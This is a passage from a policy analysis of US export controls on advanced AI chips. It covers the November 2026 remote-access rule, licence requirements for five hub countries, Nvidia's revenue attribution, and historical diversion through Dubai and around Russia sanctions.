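Renting was lawful because of how BIS had interpreted "export". Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. An operator therefore exported a chip when it shipped it, but not when a customer in Hangzhou logged in to use it.

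The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exception. The new 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that fall under the headquarters test. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement by declining to ask. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

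"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 or H200 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of these chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. For Nvidia's B200, at roughly 36,000 units each, the limit is about 330 chips.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies, but a useful one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. At the same efficiency, 760 H100s could do that work in about five months. The threshold is also lower than one the Biden administration chose for a related purpose. Under an exception for low-risk amounts, its AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient take 26.9 million units a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s.

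An operator can't always stay under the limit by dividing customers between buildings. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones combined, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and operate as one. Training a large model usually requires chips that work closely together, so the linking test covers the use that most concerns BIS. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier to spread over separate sites, so the rule may restrict it less.

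The licence requirement can also begin after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Ordinary wholesale goods, such as machine parts, have no close equivalent, because they must be physically moved to be diverted. A restricted user can gain access to a chip while it stays in its rack, which customs officers could not detect.

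Operators therefore have to find out who their customers are, and BIS expects them to check who owns those customers, directly and indirectly. But a data centre may rent capacity to a cloud company that rents it on to others, much as the office servers in Singapore reached the hospital through a reseller. The rule also covers indirect access, but an operator who rents to intermediaries may know no more about the end user than a wholesaler does.

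"Commercial recommender systems" are exempt, so a Chinese online retailer can keep renting chips abroad to decide which products to show its customers. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions".

The legality of what operators did before the rule is in dispute. In the rule's text, BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator who rented out chips in 2025 can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The government might reply that those opinions concern a service, while the headquarters test concerns the supply of chips, and that an operator who buys thousands of chips for one Chinese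 customer is closer to a purchasing agent than to a landlord. If a court accepted an argument like this, some renting that had looked lawful would count as diversion, and estimates of past diversion would rise even if no more smuggled chips were found.

### Which predictions would fail

If AI servers are as traceable as Nvidia used to argue, small and newly founded firms can't be handling most of the diverted chips, because sellers would refuse them or soon trace the machines back to them. Smugglers also couldn't hide many servers among lawful goods under ordinary descriptions. The trade would not move to a new hub when officials policed the old one, since the effective check would be at the seller rather than at the port. A higher premium would tempt more people without getting many more chips to China. The prices of late 2026, when resellers quoted $3 million for servers they did not have,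 fit the last prediction fairly well. The high share of middlemen and the Megaspeed sales count against the other predictions.

If restricted buyers mostly need computing power and can get it abroad, chips would collect where electricity and land are cheap and data centres are quick to build, which favours Malaysia and Thailand over Hong Kong. Malaysia is a poor test because it also redistributes electronics, so both theories predict chips there. The firms involved would be well-capitalised data centre operators instead of small traders, and their shipping papers would be accurate. Diversion would no longer rise reliably with demand, because many buyers would rent when chips became scarce. A customer can switch hubs within days by using a data centre in another country, if it has room, but § 744.24 applies there as well.

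This second argument was strongest while renting was lawful. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licences, many Chinese companies will lose their rented capacity after 17 February 2027. Some will make do with Chinese chips or with amounts below the threshold. The others will have a new reason to buy smuggled servers, and the old re-export routes would then be a better guide to chip diversion than they were in 2026.

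## The case against treating whole hub countries as suspect

If Chinese companies lose their rented computing power in February 2027 and turn to smugglers, US officials will more closely scrutinize the countries where smugglers buy chips. Governments and traders in those countries acknowledge that some chips are diverted there, but they object when the US government treats everyone in the country as a suspect.

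Singapore made this objection on 16 November 2026, the day the United States announced that advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries would need a licence. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who called the city "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law".

One argument against treating whole hub countries as suspect is that most of their trade is ordinary. In the example of the office servers, the Singapore distributor hid nothing, even though the hospital's name never appeared in the US export filing. The study of Chinese tariffs gives this argument some support, because even its higher estimates leave about three-quarters of the trade through Hong Kong with other explanations. But those estimates cover thousands of everyday products, so they are weak evidence about a server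 that sells in Shenzhen for more than five times its factory price.

Hub governments also regard enforcing US controls as Washington's job. Every UN member must carry out sanctions that the Security Council orders, and Singapore licenses exports of strategic goods on lists that follow international agreements. But Washington wrote the US chip controls alone, and no treaty obliges other countries to apply them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the resulting policy on 17 November (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against businesses that use the country to get round them, and it helps US officials with checks. In June 2025, for example, BIS inspected goods, documents and end use at Megaspeed.

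This is consistent with the American principle that US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country, but US law doesn't bind Singapore's police. A trader can therefore commit a crime under US law without committing one under local law, and someone there still has to find the servers, seize the records and make the arrest.

Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, especially on Super Micro (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Singaporean investigators may need records and witnesses in California to learn what a buyer told Super Micro, and American investigators may need a warehouse log in Singapore.

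### Where Nvidia sends the invoice and where the chips go

Nvidia's accounts have made Singapore look like a far bigger destination than it is. For the year to January 2025, the company listed $23.7 billion of its roughly $130.5 billion in revenue, or 18%, under Singapore. But Nvidia and Singapore's government both said that shipments to the country generated only about 1–2% of revenue, Fortune reported.

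The gap arises because Nvidia sorted its sales by billing address. Suppose an American cloud company pays for its chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the servers go from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Ohio. The sale counts towards Singapore, although the chips were never there. Treating the 18% as deliveries would overstate the value of chips shipped to Singapore by at least $21 billion.

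The gap between the two figures has since widened. According to Tham's statistics for 2025, Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips in use. Wong said that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data centre computing revenue billed to Singapore.

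The 1% figure is not very reassuring either. If it reflects Nvidia's own deliveries, it leaves out chips that Nvidia sent to a factory elsewhere and that a server maker later shipped to Singapore in finished machines. The servers in Singapore's best-known fraud case, worth about $390 million, came from server suppliers. That sum is less than 2% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in the year to January 2025, but 15–30% of what it shipped there. Advocates on either side can cite whichever percentage suits them, but neither is a rate of diversion, because a server's price covers much besides Nvidia's chips and the sales may fall in different years.

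### What counts as an offence in a hub

Prosecutors in a hub need an offence under their own law, and in Singapore they have used fraud. In early 2025 they charged three men who had allegedly misled server suppliers about who would end up using the machines. Fraud by false representation carries up to twenty years in prison there, the same maximum as a wilful breach of US export law.

The charge depends on a lie to the supplier, so a prosecutor does not have to prove where the servers ended up. That matters because Singapore's government said that the servers in the case had gone on to Malaysia and that it did not know their final destination, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). But Singapore's fraud law doesn't help if a supplier never asks who the end user is, or knows and doesn't mind, because then nobody has deceived it.

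It also requires proof of what the buyer said and knew. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed and one of its former executives over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and found insufficient evidence of offences relating to the company. Tham reports that the executive received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and is not allowed to re-enter the country.

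Malaysia went from no specific rule to a permit requirement in less than a month. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". On 18 June the trade ministry was still saying that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, though it would help other governments monitor sensitive trade. On 14 July it announced that anyone who exports, transships or sends in transit high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. It also pointed to a broader duty in the Act, which requires companies to notify the authorities at least thirty days before they move an unlisted item if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone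 will misuse it.

The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so it does not cover a server that stays in a Malaysian data centre and works for a customer in Hangzhou. In November 2026 the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of such chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A week later a deputy minister said that Malaysia would also review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). If the review compares shipments with permits, it could show how many traders have obeyed the 2025 rule.

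Taiwan has its own permit system for strategic high-tech goods, but breaching a US export control is not in itself a crime there. Prosecutors who learn that servers went to China must look for another offence, such as a false statement in the export papers. If a trader fills in every form truthfully and needs no Taiwanese permit, he may have broken only US law.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The main argument for requiring a licence before chips reach a hub is that even a successful prosecution does not bring the chips back from Shenzhen. The Biden administration applied this argument to almost the whole world in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

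| Tier | Examples | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen close allies | Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany | No national limit |
| Most other countries | Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, the UAE, Switzerland, Poland | A national limit of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

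Small orders did not count towards the national limit in the middle tier, and neither did the chips of data centre companies that passed a US security review. Those companies had their own limits. An American cloud company with the broadest approval, for example, had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

A national limit caps diversion even if nobody can tell an honest buyer from a smuggler, because a country that receives 50,000 chips can't divert more than 50,000. But it applies equally to countries with no record of diversion and countries with many cases, so Switzerland and Poland had the same limit as Malaysia.

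None of these limits took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Instead, it gave sellers guidance that listed warning signs of diversion and the checks they should make, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For the next eighteen months, a data centre company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could generally buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

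### How Washington chose five countries

The November 2026 rule formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule and replaced its worldwide licence requirement with a list of countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

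The new requirement closes much of the gap that sales into stock create. Until 19 November, a distributor in Singapore could order forty AI servers for its warehouse and look for customers later. Now the server maker needs a licence before shipping them, and the distributor may need another to transfer them to a local data centre, because the rule also covers transfers within the five countries. Applicants for US export licences normally have to name an end user, which a sale into stock does not identify.

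The official reason for choosing the five countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, is that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule gives no country-by-country evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Brazil is the hardest to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, Brazil is on the list mainly because of who might use chips there, rather than because of its re-export trade.

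Politics may have influenced the choice too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although that is normally BIS's job. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after news stories that it had ignored smuggling.

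The public record gives good reason to worry about Singapore and Malaysia, but much less reason to worry about Indonesia and Brazil. C4ADS also names India as a route, but India is not on the list. Washington may have intelligence that it can't publish without warning the people it is watching. But if a government doesn't know why its country is on the list, it doesn't know what to fix to get off it.

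Suppose that buyers in a hub place 1,000 orders a year and that 50 of them are attempts at diversion. A licence requirement for the whole country would mean applications for all 950 honest orders. If sellers instead used a check that caught 80% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest orders, it would hold up 40 attempts and 95 honest orders, and let ten attempts through. A hub government would stress that the check leaves 855 honest orders unaffected, while Washington would object to the ten missed attempts, since one order can contain thousands of chips.

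However, the licence stops more diversion than the sellers' check only if licensing officers can identify the 50 better than sellers can. They may have intelligence that no seller has. But BIS had only one officer for the whole region in 2025, and its visit to Megaspeed that June did not end US suspicions about the company. If the officers can't tell the orders apart, they will either refuse many honest buyers or approve many dishonest ones.

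### The exemption for American companies

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

The difference exists because an American parent has its managers and most of its assets within reach of US courts, so the government can punish it without anybody else's help. The remote access rule in § 744.24 still applies to these companies. But the criminal case against people linked to Super Micro suggests that an American address does not guarantee that chips won't be diverted. The new exemption, which depends on reporting, is also more generous than the Diffusion Rule was, because that rule limited how much computing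 power an American cloud company could put in any one middle-tier country.

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system. In Thailand, analysts believe some corporate customers may move to American cloud companies to be surer of getting the newest chips, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). A Thai industry source told the newspaper that local operators might have to pay for more staff and systems to check their customers. They might also have to turn some away, leaving expensive machines idle. Projects that depend on Chinese technology companies could stall. Corporate cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

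*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) warns that the rule could affect the Brazilian federal government's purchase of a supercomputer as well as private data centres. A government buying a supercomputer for its own use is unlikely to smuggle the chips, but it does not qualify for the exemption because it has no American parent.

People with an interest in the outcome made these predictions when BIS had barely begun to apply the rule. The harm will be small if BIS approves most applications within weeks, but if approvals take many months, a local operator could lose customers before it gets its licence.

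### How the five have responded

So far the governments have negotiated more than resisted. Singapore's digital minister met the head of BIS on 17 November, and the two sides agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Wong said Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment, and the government was more concerned about chips that companies and data centres use in Singapore. The rule therefore does the least harm to transshipment, the part of Singapore's trade that looks largest in Nvidia's accounts.

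Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply with the US chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for more guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences.

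Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a harder line on 1 December, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). If he meant American data centre companies, he accepted the rule for the firms it restricts least, since they need no licence to receive chips. If he meant American sellers such as Nvidia, his consent makes little difference, because they need a licence to supply a non-American investor in Malaysia whether or not the Malaysian government agrees.

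Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may put pressure on their governments through import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It can also place foreign companies on the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods. "Tolerate" could mean many things, and it is unclear from the rule's summary whether it covers Singapore, which declines to enforce US controls but lets American inspectors in. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

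### Places outside the new requirement

The November rule also restored older licence requirements for countries in BIS's Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS had to restore them when it cancelled the Diffusion Rule, which had replaced them with a single worldwide requirement. When BIS first applied its chip controls to all three groups in October 2023, the groups included Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

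Washington has since come to trust selected buyers in the UAE more, even as it trusts buyers in Singapore less. In a separate notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers in the country without a licence. It cited the two countries' military partnership, the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to invest in American data centres and related infrastructure. The approval does not extend to every trader in Dubai's free zones. But Dubai and Singapore are both classic re-export hubs, so Washington evidently considers more than how much a country re-exports.

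The country-based requirement still doesn't cover India, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea or the Philippines, although India and Taiwan have both featured in reports of diversion. A seller can ship advanced chips to a buyer in any of these places without a licence if the buyer has no Chinese parent and the seller doesn't know of a forbidden use. Sending the chips on to China would still be illegal. A smuggler who can no longer get servers delivered to Malaysia has reason to try India, much as traders rerouted goods bound for Russia after 2022.

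### What would count as movement in 2027

A fall in server shipments to the five countries would not by itself show that diversion had fallen. Honest operators will also buy less there if licences are slow, and some will build elsewhere. Comparing other countries' new imports with the data centres that open there is more useful.

Suppose the five countries import 50,000 fewer AI servers in 2027 than in 2026, while India imports 30,000 more. If 25,000 of the extra servers go into new Indian data centres, only 5,000 are left to explain, and some of those will be in warehouses waiting for power or cooling. If only 5,000 go into new data centres, 25,000 are left to explain, and diversion becomes a serious possibility.

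Prices in China help separate the remaining explanations, because smugglers will have fewer servers to sell if they don't find a new route.

| What happens in 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Imports fall in the five countries and rise elsewhere by more than new data centres can use; Chinese prices ease | Diversion has moved |
| Imports fall in the five countries, with no unexplained rise elsewhere; Chinese prices stay very high | Diversion has fallen because chips are harder to get |
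| Imports fall in the five countries; licensed sales to China resume and Chinese prices drop | Lawful supply has replaced some diversion |
| Imports in the five countries hold steady, but American cloud companies receive most of them | Lawful buyers have changed, which says little about diversion |

Licensed sales are the factor most likely to obscure the November rule's effect. If Beijing lets in more licensed H200s, Chinese companies will need fewer smuggled ones, and observers might wrongly attribute that change to the rule. Comparing chip prices would help distinguish the two explanations. If licensed sales were the cause, H200s would become cheaper in China, but Blackwell servers, which have no lawful route into the country, would lose much less of their premium.

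The rule took effect three days after its announcement, with a 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way, so figures for late 2026 will mix old sales with new ones. Data centres that fail to get licences for their Chinese customers by 17 February 2027 may then sell their servers. Figures from April 2027 onwards will be the first reasonably clear of both effects.

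## What earlier diversions through hubs show

Counterfeiters, nuclear smugglers and Russian importers were evading bans through third countries long before the November rule, and investigators and economists have studied all three. If these trades followed a common pattern, chip smugglers will probably follow it too. Otherwise, the five predictions have little support beyond a model and one study of Chinese tariffs.

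### Fake goods and free zones

In 2018 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) tested whether countries with more free zones export more counterfeits. The OECD's *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones* argues that light regulation of the zones gives "rogue operators" a relatively safe place to work. Wajsman (2018), in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones*, presented the statistics for EUIPO. They combine a database of free zones with an earlier estimate, based on customs seizures, of the fakes that each economy exported in 2011–13. The model is roughly:

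ln Cᵢₜ = α + β ln Xᵢ + γ ln Zᵢₜ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

C is the value of fakes from economy i in year t, and X measures the economy's free zones. Z covers other possible influences, such as total exports, income per person, corruption and red tape. δ accounts for changes that affected every economy in a given year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

One additional free zone was associated with 5.9% more counterfeit exports. A 1% rise in the number of firms in the zones was associated with 0.29% more, and a 1% rise in the number of employees with 0.21% more.

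Wajsman concluded that the number and size of zones "significantly affects" trade in fakes, but the regression can only show that the two are correlated. Each economy has the same zone figure in all three years, so the regression can't compare a country before and after it opens a zone. It compares countries that have many zones with countries that have few, and these differ in other ways. A country with many shoe and electronics factories may attract both free zones and counterfeiters. Controlling for total exports doesn't remove that problem, because a dollar of oil counts the same as a dollar of shoes. Customs officers may also open more boxes from places they already distrust, which would raise the seizure figures for those places even if they sent no more fakes than others.

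The effect is also less alarming than it sounds. If the number of firms in a country's zones doubled, the 0.29 figure would imply about 22% more fakes, so there would be fewer fakes per firm. The 5.9% increase for each additional zone can't hold over a wide range, because it would mean that a country with a hundred more zones than its neighbour exports about 300 times as many fakes.

Counterfeiters have also found ways to depend less on warehouses. By 2025 the OECD and EUIPO were reporting that counterfeiters increasingly sent goods in small parcels, which customs officers struggle to screen. Counterfeiting is the poorest guide to chips of the three trades, because a 130-kilogram server can't go by post as a fake watch can.

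### Dubai, the Khan network and Iran

Nuclear smuggling is closer to the chip trade, because the goods were specialised and governments restricted them for security reasons. *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne, 2012) explains why so much of it went through Dubai. The emirate was stable, had good ports and had traded with Iran for generations. Foreigners could easily set up a company in one of its free zones, and before 2007 the UAE had no law controlling exports of sensitive goods.

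The *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, begins its list of diversions in 1982. That year a West German dealer sent seventy tons of heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, from China to Dubai. Sixty tons went on to India and ten to Argentina.

The best-known user of the route was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold uranium enrichment equipment to other governments. His associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan based in Dubai, allegedly arranged to send two containers of centrifuge parts through the city to Iran in 1994–95, for $3 million. In 2002 and 2003, a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made four shipments of centrifuge parts to a Dubai trading company. In October 2003, authorities seized five containers of centrifuge parts on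 their way from Dubai to Libya. Two weeks later, Tahir arranged another delivery to Libya by the same route.

Computers were also shipped by this route. The US Commerce Department found that between 2001 and 2003 Super Net Computers, a UAE firm, ordered servers, motherboards and computer cases from the United States and forwarded them to Iran. According to the FBI, two men exported American computers to Iran from 2005 to 2012 while naming the UAE as the destination.

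This list of diversions through the UAE contains only the cases that somebody discovered, mostly American investigators looking for goods bound for Iran. It can't show what share of all diversion went through the UAE, or what share of the UAE's trade was diversion. It does show that buyers from several countries kept returning to the same hub for more than twenty years.

### What American pressure changed

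The UAE told the United Nations in December 2004 that it would finish a draft export control law "in the very near future". It still had no law in February 2007, when BIS proposed a new category of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", to which American exporters would need licences. BIS made clear it had the UAE in mind, and Shulman (2007), the Wisconsin Project's general counsel, urged it to put the UAE among the first countries in the category. The UAE enacted its law that August. According to a leaked American cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, an official said that the part on strategic goods was modelled on Singapore's law because the UAE saw itself as a similar regional trading hub.

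Enforcing the law took much longer. Dunne found that, as of March 2012, the UAE had not published the list of goods that needed a licence or adopted the regulations for issuing licences. In the meantime it closed bank accounts, cancelled visas and withdrew business licences. Newspapers reported in 2010 that the authorities had shut down more than forty companies, but Dunne found that they had closed 41 bank accounts under money-laundering and terrorist-finance laws.

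The UAE also distinguished between UN sanctions, which it enforced, and American ones, which it mostly didn't. In 2006 Washington asked it to search a container of American aluminium on its way to Iran. The aluminium was on no international control list, and the UAE refused, suggesting that the US Navy intercept the ship instead. The UAE would detain and return a consignment that came straight from the United States in breach of American controls, but it normally let goods through if they came by way of another country, so one extra stop was enough to avoid the check. Singapore makes a similar distinction today between UN sanctions and American controls.

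Diversion through Dubai continued after 2007. According to the FBI, three people ran a scheme between October 2007 and June 2011 to buy more than 105,000 parts and send them to Iran through a Dubai company. The Wisconsin Project reports that another exporter sent Iran vacuum pump equipment suitable for uranium enrichment through a UAE free zone at least seven times between December 2007 and November 2008. After the law passed, the Washington Institute, a US think-tank, estimated that Dubai had 8,000 Iranian businesses and 1,200 trading companies, and reported that the authorities had seized several illicit shipments. These reports don't show whether total diversion fell, because more seizures can mean more smuggling or better policing.

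Dunne argues that American pressure mattered less after 2008, when the UAE decided to build nuclear power stations. It needed foreign suppliers to trust that equipment for its reactors would not end up in Iran, so it had its own reason to control exports. Malaysia may have a similar reason today, because its data centre industry depends on American chips. The UAE's rules are now much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information* describes permit requirements for importing and exporting goods on four international control lists. These requirements apply equally in the free zones. For goods passing through the country, however, it mentions a permit requirement only for items on the nuclear list.

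### How fast trade with Russia moved

The data on diversion to Russia are much better. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, Britain, the United States and their allies banned exports of thousands of products to Russia. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them into Russia with few checks.

In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) tested whether traders used these countries to get round the bans. They used monthly data on EU and British exports of each product from 2017 to 2023 and made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, the three neighbours and the rest of the world, and banned and permitted goods. Suppose exports of a banned machine to Kyrgyzstan rose by 80% and exports of permitted furniture by 30%, while exports of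 both to the rest of the world rose by 10%. The machine's extra growth would be (80 − 10) − (30 − 10), or 50 percentage points. General growth in Kyrgyzstan's economy couldn't explain this difference, because it would have raised furniture imports too.

Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose roughly 25–45% more than exports of permitted goods. There was no such gap before the war. It first appeared in April 2022, within weeks of the main sanctions, and new routes took two to four months to set up.

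About half of the extra trade never reached the neighbours. Trucks bound for Kyrgyzstan can drive through Russia, and many loads declared for Kyrgyzstan when they left the EU don't appear in Kyrgyzstan's import records. In one customs category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded 89–110% of what the EU and Britain reported sending them between 2017 and 2021, but only 30% in 2022. These goods needed no warehouse, distributor or free zone, so much of the best-documented rerouting to Russia did not pass through a hub.

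*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, looked at the trade from Russia's side, using Russian customs records of individual import deals, about 12 million of them in 2022 alone. The records include the trademark on the goods, so the study could follow a Western brand even when a trader in Hong Kong, Serbia or the UAE sold it. Such traders' share of Russia's imports of Western brands began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and was close to 40% by mid-2023. Almost a quarter of the imports of sanctioned Western brands came by new routes, meaning that the data showed no earlier sales of that product under that trademark from that country.

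### How much of the lost trade came back

Rerouting was quick, but it replaced only a small part of the trade that Russia lost. The two studies give different figures because they count different things. *Lost in transit* covers goods shipped from the EU and Britain to the three neighbours. *Decision to leave* covers Western brands wherever they were made, but largely misses goods that enter Russia from inside its customs union. It also shows how far Russian buyers switched to brands from countries that imposed no sanctions, chiefly China.

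The embargo on Russian oil provides a contrast, and *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of a blocked trade can be redirected to other markets.

| Trade that sanctions blocked | What replaced it | Share of the loss replaced |
|---|---|---|
| EU and British exports of banned goods to Russia | Shipments by way of Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Under 10% (Chupilkin and colleagues, *Lost in transit*) |
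| Direct sales to Russia of Western-branded industrial and dual-use goods | The same brands, sold by traders in neutral countries | About 20% (Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave*) |
| The same direct sales | Other brands from neutral countries | 23–40% (Chupilkin and colleagues, *Decision to leave*) |
| Russian crude oil exports by sea to sanctioning countries | Sales to other buyers | 90–95% (*Economic Power in International Trade*) |

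Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. On these figures, 40% to 57% of the lost trade in Western industrial and dual-use goods had no replacement of either kind.

One barrel of crude can usually replace another, so Russia could sell India the oil it had been selling to Europe. A factory that needs a particular German machine has fewer options. AI chips are more like the machine, which suggests that most of the chips a ban stops from being sold to China will not get there by another route.

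Individual products varied widely around the 10% average, though. For more than 450 products, extra exports to the three neighbours amounted to over half of the fall in direct exports to Russia. For portable computers, the increase was $84 million, well over 100% of the fall. This may be because traders were also replacing laptops that used to reach Russia from outside the EU and Britain. Laptops are compact and expensive for their weight, as are AI servers compared with industrial machinery, so the 10% average could be a poor guide to chips. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) repeats both the low average and the high figures for some products, but it is a newer version of the same research, so it doesn't confirm the results independently.

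Other researchers disagree about how important the neighbours were. *Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to it. For re-exports, a more direct sign of diversion, the difference was 8 points, but data existed for only three friendly countries (Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan). *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) found only limited evidence that goods from the EU reached Russia through friendly countries.

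The missing trucks may explain part of the disagreement. Ito looks for products that a third country both buys from the EU and sells to Russia. The third country never records selling a load that vanishes inside Russia, so this method would miss about half the trade that *Lost in transit* found.

### Electronics for the battlefield

The sanctioning countries also keep a common list of fifty types of goods that Russia's weapons industry needs most, including processors, radio equipment, bearings and machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows these goods for the KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv. Russia's imports of them have fallen by more than half in value since the invasion, even though its arms factories need more of them. About 75% now come from China.

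Much of that is Chinese-made and so is not diversion, but Hong Kong replaced the sanctioning countries as Russia's supplier in two categories of chips, which Risinger and Hilgenstock think could mean that Western chips still make up most of the supply. The quantities are smaller than before. An earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Hong Kong became the largest source of integrated circuits, the most sensitive group, but its monthly sales hardly make up for what Dutch suppliers alone used to send.

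The true totals are certainly higher. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the tracker depends on what other countries say they exported. The UAE, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* reports a watchdog's claim that shipments of some of the listed goods from Central Asia increased in 2025, but Kazakhstan's figures end too early to check it.

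### What Russia paid

Estimates of the premium Russia paid range from about a quarter of the ordinary price to three times that price, mainly because they compare different things. *Decision to leave* estimates that prices for Western brands rose by an extra 25% or so on average, compared with similar goods under neutral brands. *Lost in transit* found that the average value per unit of exports from the three neighbours to Russia rose by around 70%, part of which was probably the middlemen's cut.

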